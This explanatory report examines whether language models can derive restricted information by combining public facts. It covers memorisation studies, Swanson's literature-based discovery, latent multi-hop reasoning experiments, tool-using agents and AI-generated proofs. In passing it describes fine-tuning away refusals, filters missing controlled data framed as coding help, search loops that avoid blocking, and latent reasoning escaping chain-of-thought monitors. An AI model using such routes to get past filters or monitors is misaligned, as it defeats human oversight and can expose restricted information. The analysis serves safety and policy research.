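# Whether large language models can produce restricted content by synthesising information from public sources

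## Retrieval, synthesis and extrapolation

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train these models mostly on publicly available text, such as web pages, books, journal articles and computer code. Governments restrict some kinds of information, such as weapon designs, and developers have their own rules about what their models may tell people. Most of the legal restrictions make some exception for information that is already public. But several public facts can together imply something that nobody has published, so a model trained on public text may still produce information that these exceptions don't cover.

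Suppose a factory keeps its daily output confidential. The water authority publishes the factory's permit, which puts its water use at 1,200,000 litres a year. A journalist at a trade magazine writes that each unit of the product takes 40 litres of water. The union posts online a labour agreement that provides for 300 working days a year. Dividing the annual water use by the number of working days gives 4,000 litres a day, and dividing that by 40 litres per unit gives the confidential output, 100 units a day.

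The estimate of 100 units a day required no leak, but it rests on assumptions that appear in none of the three documents. If a fifth of the water goes to cleaning and the canteen, the factory makes 80 units a day. If this plant needs 44 litres per unit, it makes about 91. If the permit sets a ceiling instead of recording actual use, 100 is only the most the factory could make. A competitor would probably still find the estimate useful.

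### From recall to extrapolation

A model could do at least five different things with these documents, and arguments about restricted content often run them together.

| Step | What the model writes about the factory | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The permit's sentence on water use, word for word | Retrieval |
| Paraphrase | The plant gets through 1.2 million litres annually | Retrieval |
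| Gathering | The water use, the litres per unit and the working days, side by side, with no conclusion | Synthesis, in a weak form |
| Deduction | The plant makes 100 units a day | Synthesis |
| Extrapolation | A new rinsing process would need only 30 litres a unit, enough for 133 units a day on the same water | Extrapolation |

Retrieval cannot produce a discovery because, as *Untangling Text Data Mining* explains, whoever wrote the document must already have known what is in it. Gathering is harder to classify, because every item on the list is public but the list itself may be new. For someone who had no idea that a labour agreement mattered, the list is most of the answer. The rinsing process is different again, because nothing in the permit, the article or the agreement shows that it would work, and it remains a guess until an engineer tries it.

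*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) divides the scale a little differently, into memorisation (near-exact reproduction of a text), comprehension (associations that survive rewording) and reasoning (a search through intermediate ideas until a connection is found). Its main warning is that a correct answer does not show which of these produced it. A model trained on three maths problems of some type may have to reason through a fourth, whereas one trained on 10,000 can probably solve the next without reasoning.

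The factory example has the same problem. If an analyst had posted "about 100 units a day" on a blog, and the blog was in the training data, the model's answer would look like deduction but be only recall. Anyone who wants to demonstrate synthesis must first establish that the conclusion did not already appear in a source, which is harder than it sounds.

### What is inside a language model

Training begins with a network of arbitrary numbers, called weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. Once training ends, the model retains only the weights and has no stored documents to consult.

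Fine-tuning is a further and usually much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into a chatbot that answers questions, and to teach it to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as the earlier training, so someone with access to them can also fine-tune the model to stop declining those requests.

The model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Nwadike and colleagues argue that this limits how many dependent steps it can complete in one go. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, loosens the limit because the model can read its own partial results. In the factory example, it would write down "4,000 litres a day" and then divide that number.

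Many products also give the model search tools that can look up web pages during a conversation, so the permit need not have been in the training data. Leaving a subject out of the training text may therefore not keep the model ignorant of it.

Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers, where they can filter requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary who has the weights can use a model without restrictions, but access to an ordinary chat window may be enough to obtain controlled information.

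### "A reasoning engine, not a fact database"

That article supports its case by quoting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who described his company's models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". It argues that if models reason, they can produce controlled data that has never been published, and an exemption for published information would not cover that data.

Altman used the phrase in March 2023, around the release of GPT-4, in an interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) places it in a passage on hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented things with confidence. Altman was cautioning people against using ChatGPT as a primary source of facts. In his next sentence he conceded that models "can also act as a fact database", and he then said that OpenAI wanted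 them to do "something closer to the ability to reason, not to memorize". A warning about accuracy and a statement of ambition are fairly weak evidence about what a model's output contains.

The description is still partly right, and later experiments on how models combine separately learned facts support it. But models also memorise, sometimes on a large scale. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, where each factor is the probability of the correct token given everything before it. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time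 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The researchers therefore counted anything above 0.1% as extraction, reasoning that a model almost never reaches that level on a text it has not memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was the exception. It had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. When the researchers prompted it with the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

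Much more text seems to be extractable from larger models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the extractable share of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.21% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 20.91% in the 70-billion version. Tests for exact copying also miss some memorisation. One passage had no measurable chance of being reproduced word for word but an 86% chance of appearing with a handful of small edits, so verbatim recall and paraphrase are hard to separate in practice.

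Recall and reasoning are only partly separate inside the model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the components of a 7-billion-weight model by how sharply its prediction error, averaged over a sample of text, changes when they are altered. The components with little effect on this average were those the model relied on to recite memorised passages. When the researchers removed them, recitation fell and logical reasoning survived, but arithmetic and the recall of facts got worse. The model could still pick facts out of a text it was given.

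This finding does not fit neatly on the scale above. The factory calculation counts as synthesis, but a model without the documents would have to recall three figures and do two divisions, and both recall and arithmetic declined along with recitation. The model tested was small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

Chess provides another way to separate recall from reasoning, since a player can handle well-known positions from memory but has to think about new ones. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models that did not write out their reasoning played no better than random in positions unlike those in their training data. Written reasoning helped, but each token of it improved play less in unfamiliar positions. The term "reasoning engine" therefore fits a model better when it can write out its reasoning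 than when it answers immediately. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) observes that a useful model needs both abilities, because it has to recall facts exactly and also compose sentences that nobody has written.

Whether a model's output is described as retrieval or synthesis has legal consequences, and the description that favours a developer depends on the law. In the copyright lawsuits that Cooper and colleagues discuss, authors call models copying machines, and developers answer that the weights hold only statistical correlations. Under a rule that exempts published information, a developer would prefer to say that the model recalled public text, since such text is likely to be exempt and a new synthesis may not be.

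### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in a 1986 paper that published writing can contain unpublished conclusions, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (1989) lists several forms of such knowledge, including a hidden refutation of a hypothesis and an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises. The factory's output is an undrawn conclusion, as was Swanson's best-known case.

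Raynaud's disease makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some medical researchers had reported that patients with the disease could have abnormally viscous blood. Others, working on diet, had found that an ingredient of fish oil lowers blood viscosity. Together, these findings implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but no one had suggested this in print. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on blood changes and Raynaud's. There were virtually no references from either group to the other, so a reader who followed citations, as most researchers do, would not have got from one to the other.

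A clinical trial followed, in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks in the fish-oil group. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying illness, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, against 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for the method. That seems fair, though the trial was small and the benefit was narrower than originally hypothesised.

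There is good evidence that the literature contained an unstated hypothesis, since Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, repeated Swanson's exercise and found the same connection. Reading could not settle whether the hypothesis was true, because fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a review of ten years' work, say they were not trying to prove such links, only to draw attention to ones worth investigating. The factory sum is a much tighter inference, because division adds no doubt beyond what is already in the figures. The fish-oil idea is a hypothesis, so it already leans towards extrapolation.

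By 1996 the pair had seven examples. For one of them, a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, Swanson had assembled eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported results supporting it. The pair chose these successes themselves, so the examples establish that hidden conclusions exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Finding the good ones is the hard part. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues call the number of possible chains of this kind astronomical and note that more surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true, other things being equal. A system that generated every possible combination would be useless without some judgement about which to pursue.

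### Restricted by law, or by the developer

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US rules on arms exports, restrict "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or operate defence articles. Just Security reads this definition as depending only on content, so a schematic for a missile guidance system would count whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

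Developers, by contrast, set their own policies. In the same 2023 interview, Altman told ABC that a team at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT could share with users, and that ChatGPT would not explain how to make a bomb. Good Morning America reported that he also expected other developers to leave out some of these limits.

The two kinds of restriction often cover different material. A company may set its model to withhold instructions that are available in public libraries, which the arms rules would generally not restrict. A filter built to catch obviously dangerous requests may also let controlled technical data through when the request looks like routine help with code. Whether a model refuses or answers is therefore poor evidence of whether the law restricts the information.

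The factory example also shows that the subject involves two separate questions. The first is whether a model can pick three dull documents out of millions, notice that they belong together and get the sum right. The second is whether it adds anything to what people could manage without it. A patient clerk with a search engine might find the factory's output in an afternoon, so the model would save some time but add little else, whereas the fish-oil connection took a specialist a good deal of trial and error.

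The law could go either way even if the first two answers were clear. Every input to the factory sum is public, but the figure of 100 units a day appears nowhere. A regulator who wanted to treat that figure as unpublished would also have to show that nobody had published it. Swanson's 1986 paper, quoted in Adam Shutz's *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*, points out that no one can ever verify that a search has retrieved everything relevant to a problem.

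## How models combine facts learned separately

If the factory's permit, the trade article and the labour agreement appeared only in a model's training data, the model can recall the figures and do the divisions one at a time by writing out its reasoning. If it has to answer at once, it must do all of this inside the network before it writes a word, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Latent reasoning matters for restricted content partly because it leaves no written trace for a developer to check. Most experiments on it use trivia, which is harmless and easy to mark. The model has to answer questions that take two or more steps, without writing the steps down.

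### A question in two steps

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a "hop", and Lennon is the "bridge entity", whom the model has to identify to answer the question even though the question does not name him.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result up, and the computation for a token normally goes through the stack once. Some evidence suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact that Lennon performed the song is stored around layer 10 and the fact of his marriage around layer 20. The model can then retrieve Lennon first and his wife afterwards. If the two facts are the other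 way round, it retrieves Lennon at layer 20, after the computation has passed the layer that stores the marriage. Writing "John Lennon" solves the problem, because the name then enters at the bottom of the stack.

The order of the layers cannot fully explain why models struggle to combine facts. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, the two facts needed for a question would be in the right order half the time. A model that knew both facts should therefore answer at least half of such questions correctly, but models often do much worse.

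Small models can learn to chain lookups. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 system, on questions about invented people and their teachers, instructors and so on. Given enough examples, the models answered questions of up to four hops perfectly. Inside a four-hop model, the researchers could read off the bridge entities in order from the lower layers to the higher ones. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops.

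The amount of training data needed grows much faster. With 20 possible relations at each hop, there are 20² = 400 ways to build a two-hop question, 8,000 for three hops and 160,000 for four. The models needed about ten times as many example questions for three hops as for two, and a hundred times as many for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the number of examples needed for two-hop questions was enough for four-hop questions. So the models needed more data mainly because there were more possible combinations, and much less because the chain was longer.

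A model trained on the web may answer the question about *Imagine* correctly without going through Lennon, because many documents mention the song and Yoko Ono together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports a test designed to avoid such shortcuts by excluding every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. On the rest, the best models reached 80% on the paper's measure of latent combination when the entity linking the two facts was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

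### Invented facts

Filtering questions in this way is never fully convincing, because it is very hard to search an entire training corpus for hidden connections. Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching models made-up facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No web page links Russ to Showing, so a model that gives Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse must have combined the two facts.

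The researchers wrote 693 of these chains and fine-tuned four models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models had examples of how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open-weight models, the researchers could check for partial knowledge by measuring the probability of the correct city, which was about the same as that of a city picked at random from the other answers.

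Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to fix this failure, but neither helped. They forced the first fact of each chain into the model's lower layers and the second into its upper layers, which should have fixed any problem with their order. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its intermediate layers.

Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help. The models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, since the model knew of Scala's creator from its original training. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the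 combined question immediately about 20% of the time, so it joined at most around a third of the pairs where it knew both facts. This rate is modest, but it is good evidence of latent reasoning, because nothing on the web connects Nadia to Scala's creator.

The researchers suspect that the problem comes from the bridge entity's two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that produces a name may not work for looking up facts about it. The researchers say they cannot explain why the mixed case works, since Scala also has to play both roles.

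### City 50337

Combining two facts is one kind of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts that were in its training data but are not in its prompt. A model might also combine many weak clues, each of which reveals little alone. This is closer to the concern about restricted content, which is that a developer could remove every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave hundreds of documents that contain clues to it.

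Treutlein and colleagues (2024) formally defined this ability in *Connecting the Dots* and called it inductive out-of-context reasoning. The definition starts from a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city. One procedure, φ_T(z), generates training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ that depend on z but don't state it. Another, φ_E(z), generates test questions Q, which take a different form from the documents and which a model can answer well only if it has worked out z. The researchers fine-tune the model on the documents, then ask the questions without the documents in the prompt.

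In their best-known experiment, z was Paris. The documents called it "City 50337" and gave only its distance and compass direction from known cities, for example that it lies 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. They also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, to stop the model from matching the figures to ones it had memorised.

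The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples each. The examples used codes in place of the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with 5,045 examples per city, and none asked what a code stood for. When the researchers asked, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also had the models pick a typical local food from five dishes, four of which came from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Answering the food question takes two steps, from the code to the country and from the country to the dish.

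A model might guess Paris for any unidentified city, so Treutlein and colleagues compared these results with two baselines. For open questions, the baseline was how often the models gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, it was GPT-3.5's performance before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without written reasoning. On the city task, it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models are therefore unlikely to have recalled individual distances and triangulated when asked, and had probably already identified the city as Paris during training. This result doesn't show that models generally learn better from training than from a prompt, because Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks suited to demonstrating inference during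 training and made no special effort to improve the prompting method.

Another of their tasks shows that models can combine clues that each carry very little information. Each training document contained a single flip of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked directly, all the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned further. This difference let the researchers correctly identify the coin used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

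The ability was unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. After seeing only the inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions, it could write down simple rules such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. It was also helped by an instruction in every city example saying that the codes stood for real cities. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this in settings that matter for safety, which would require far more complex inferences.

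The models may also have learned something simpler than it appears. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal state. Training only such a vector worked about as well. They hypothesise that the model already has an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses for questions about Japanese food and much else, and that training pushes the city's code towards it.

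If so, the model attaches a new label to a concept it already has. City 50337 would then be weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, where the worry is that a model will reach a conclusion for which it has no concept yet. The hypothesis is uncertain, because a vector that turned a code into London should resemble the difference between the model's internal states for "London" and for the code, but the learned vectors did not. Separate training runs also produced quite different vectors.

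Still, the explanation fits the case of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. Her name and City 50337 were both invented, but training linked each to something the model already knew well, whereas Russ, Hay and Showing were all new to it.

### Exposure during training

In 2026, two teams studied why it would help for a model to have learned the last part of the chain well. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data.

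In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 single facts about made-up entities and 273,600 two-hop combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of all the combinations. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions even when the first fact had never been part of a combination, but it failed when the second fact had never been part of one.

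They attribute this to the different functions of the model's lower and upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to retrieve a second fact about it. Training on single facts doesn't train the upper layers to do this.

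The researchers then changed the design to run the computation through the same layers twice. In this "looped" model, the weights that handle single facts also handle the second hop. Accuracy on the questions the original model had failed on rose from near chance to 84–97%. On equivalent natural-language questions built from real facts, looped models scored 62–79%.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found an even stricter limit. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. Their models recalled single facts about 97% of the time, but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?"

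Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. In the best case, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76%. For people who had never appeared in a combined text, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% whatever the format. They conclude that the models had learned associations around particular people from the added text, rather than a general method of combining facts.

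Both findings would explain the contrast between Hay and Scala. Nothing in the training data used Hay's birthplace as a second step, whereas people discuss Scala's creator in many contexts online. But the models were tiny (the largest Karmim and colleagues trained had 774 million weights), and their worlds were artificial. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, would provide enough exposure on their own. They also argue that larger models would not change their main result, because adding weights does not add the missing training text. The largest models' results make that harder to believe, at least for well-known facts.

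*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) covers 64 models that fall between these toy models and commercial ones, with up to 8 billion weights and training on one or two trillion tokens. Its two-hop test puts the facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them from training. Three sentences give three people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

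Almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-weight models of the standard design did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared once the test included 500 tokens of unrelated text. This seems to conflict with the finding that Llama 3 8B can combine facts in its prompt, but Llama 3 8B had read roughly fifteen times as much text and had been fine-tuned as a chatbot, while Allen-Zhu tested models straight after their initial training. Finding out where the skill becomes reliable would be expensive, because each of the largest runs costs about $100,000. Allen-Zhu accepts that larger models may well learn it.

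### Larger and newer models

Large language models can combine facts they learned separately, at least when the facts are familiar. A good test links two facts through a number, as in asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few web pages would mention Tesla's age at death and that element together, so a model is unlikely to answer correctly just from having seen the two together. On a set of questions like this, answered without writing any steps, GPT-4 (2023) gets 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gets 31% and 7%. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 60% and 34%, although no model was clearly above chance at four hops. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

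The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain. Google offers no way to turn off the model's written reasoning, so testers have to suppress it indirectly, and the model may have done some reasoning they didn't see.

The 60% also depends on following the question with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but the extra tokens give the model more computation. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro answers 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly, so a quick test with a plain prompt can understate what a model can do.

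Scale seems to matter for facts in the prompt as well. When the prompt contains lookup tables for every hop and repeats the problem several times, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than three quarters of four-hop questions. The models that Allen-Zhu trained could barely manage two hops over seven sentences.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions covering a much wider range of problems, including maths and coding. They prevented the models from reasoning in writing and compared the results with the time a person needs. GPT-5.5, the best model, had a 50% chance of answering a question that takes a person about three minutes. That time had doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the uncertainty range for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days.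 Some of the questions test recall more than reasoning, and an AI model estimated many of the human times.

On that trend, models would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that already in 2026, with early measurements of around 30 minutes. It also does far better on long chains of trivia than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One chain starts from the airport that serves Belgrade. The model has to identify the inventor it is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. In longer versions, the model must first identify Belgrade as the last national capital on the Danube before the sea.

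| Where the question starts | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so the table is better evidence of where Astra starts to fail than of its average accuracy. Adding one very well-known fact, that Einstein was born in Ulm, cut Astra's success rate from 62% to 20%.

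The reason for the jump is unclear. Astra apparently uses a looped design, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that looping should help with this kind of question. But OpenAI credits the model's greater general intelligence rather than the looping.

These results conflict less than they first appear to. The failures come from small models or from facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, while the successes come from very large models and facts that appear all over the web. Shortcuts probably inflate some of the successes on older question sets, but they can't easily explain success on chains of facts linked by arbitrary numbers. It is still uncertain whether a very large model can combine two obscure facts that appeared in separate training documents. Finding out would require something like the Russ and Hay test on a model like Astra.

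### From trivia to hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments involved anything dangerous, and it is unclear how far their results apply to restricted content. A two-hop question specifies which facts to retrieve and in what order. Before Swanson, nobody studying Raynaud's disease had a question that mentioned both the disease and fish oil, and much of his achievement was seeing that there was one to ask. The answers in these experiments are also single words or numbers, whereas building a weapon requires a long procedure with many quantities that must be right, some of which can only be determined by experiment.

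The City 50337 test favoured the model in other ways. The model received thousands of consistent clues about each city and almost nothing else. Real documents about a sensitive subject would be fewer, messier and surrounded by enormous amounts of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues note that these differences could make inference harder, but that the greater variety of ordinary training data might also make it easier.

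If exposure matters as much as the small-model experiments suggest, latent reasoning is weakest where a synthesis would be most original. Models most easily combine facts that people have already discussed together, and in those cases somebody has often published the conclusion too. Facts from two literatures that never refer to each other are harder to combine. The fish-oil case might be easier than most such cases because blood viscosity, which links the two fields, was a familiar topic in both.

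Treating failures of latent reasoning as a safeguard would still be a mistake. The models that scored at chance on questions about Russ's spouse did well on the same questions when they could write out the steps, which ordinary users routinely let models do. If a model fails to give a restricted conclusion immediately, a developer learns little about whether it can reach that conclusion.

Latent reasoning, in which a model combines several facts before it writes anything, can make models harder to supervise. Some developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of harmful plans, but a model that reasons latently could reach a restricted conclusion without the monitor seeing how. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured what models could work out without showing their reasoning, and that they have no evidence of models actually hiding it. Latent reasoning also affects whether deleting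 a fact from the training data is enough when the clues to it remain, which has to be tested through experiments with data filtering and unlearning.

The factory example is close to the worst case for a model working from memory. Karmim and colleagues presented every biography in five wordings because earlier research had found that models could not reliably recall the facts otherwise. A model might not learn the figure in a permit that appears only once, on a water authority's website, in which case it could not do the division. With a search tool, it could look the figure up.

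## Written reasoning, search and results found in no source

Most of the obstacles to latent reasoning disappear when a model can write at length, search for documents and run code. It can work from its notes and the documents it finds instead of having to recall and combine everything at once, and it can use code for the arithmetic.

Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a 20-step chain right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it then checks every step and corrects nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.5%, and the whole chain comes out right about 90% of the time. How far written reasoning can go therefore depends heavily on whether the model can check its own work, which varies greatly between subjects.

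### The factory question, with tools

Suppose someone asks a model with these tools how many units the factory makes a day, without supplying any documents. The model searches for the figure itself and finds nothing. It then splits the question into smaller ones. A factory's output should be roughly proportional to what it uses and what it ships, so the model looks for figures on electricity, water and deliveries. The electricity search fails. The water search finds the permit, and a search for the product finds the trade article, which gives a figure of 40 litres per unit. The model notes both figures and their sources. It needs the number of working days to connect them, so it searches for the labour agreement.

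Next the model combines the figures in a few lines of code, which give 100 units a day. Rerunning the code is quick, so it also tries less favourable assumptions. If a fifth of the water goes on cleaning and each unit takes 44 litres, the result is 73 units a day. To narrow the range, the model looks for evidence unrelated to water. A published council traffic survey counted two full lorries leaving the loading bay each working day, and the haulage firm's website gives the load as 45 units. That makes 90 units a day, which fits the water figures if a tenth of the water goes on cleaning.

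Unlike the trivia questions, this question doesn't specify which facts to retrieve, so the model has to guess, but a wrong guess only leads to a failed search. The loop also makes the answer difficult to block, because no single search looks suspicious and the confidential figure doesn't appear until the model combines its notes.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a loop like this on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that around 10,000 agents (models working with tools over many steps) split into groups that tried different approaches, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. Codex,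 OpenAI's coding agent, collected promising partial results, which then went into later prompts.

The agents had a solution after 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, took another 17 hours. The proof covers fluids acted on by a smooth outside force and does not settle the case with no outside force.

### New theorems

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger matrices also differ only in their plus and minus signs. Fast methods exist for the determinant. The conjecture is that none can exist for the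 permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k log n), once n is large enough. Both companies' proofs come with Lean versions. Aaronson's first impression was that the two use similar techniques and finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs reached a new conclusion partly by a very old method.

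A day later, OpenAI released a proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n×n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and researchers have been looking for the lowest possible exponent since. The proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that it was 2, so a model that merely repeated what experts believed would have got this wrong.

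Some of the recent proofs are clearly synthesis. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including one that proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that this paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two other problems. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the problems "could not be farther apart".

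Other proofs look stranger. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In a message that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Strictly, even this counts as synthesis, since a theorem follows from axioms that anyone can look up, although nobody had found how to derive this one from them.

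djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight. The figures don't support this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

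Counts of successes can overstate reliability. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results and counted 63% of those results as full solutions, which is roughly 234, or 6% of the problems the model tried. OpenAI also withdrew three of the proofs within days. A low success rate matters less when someone can easily pick out the correct answers, as Lean makes possible in mathematics.

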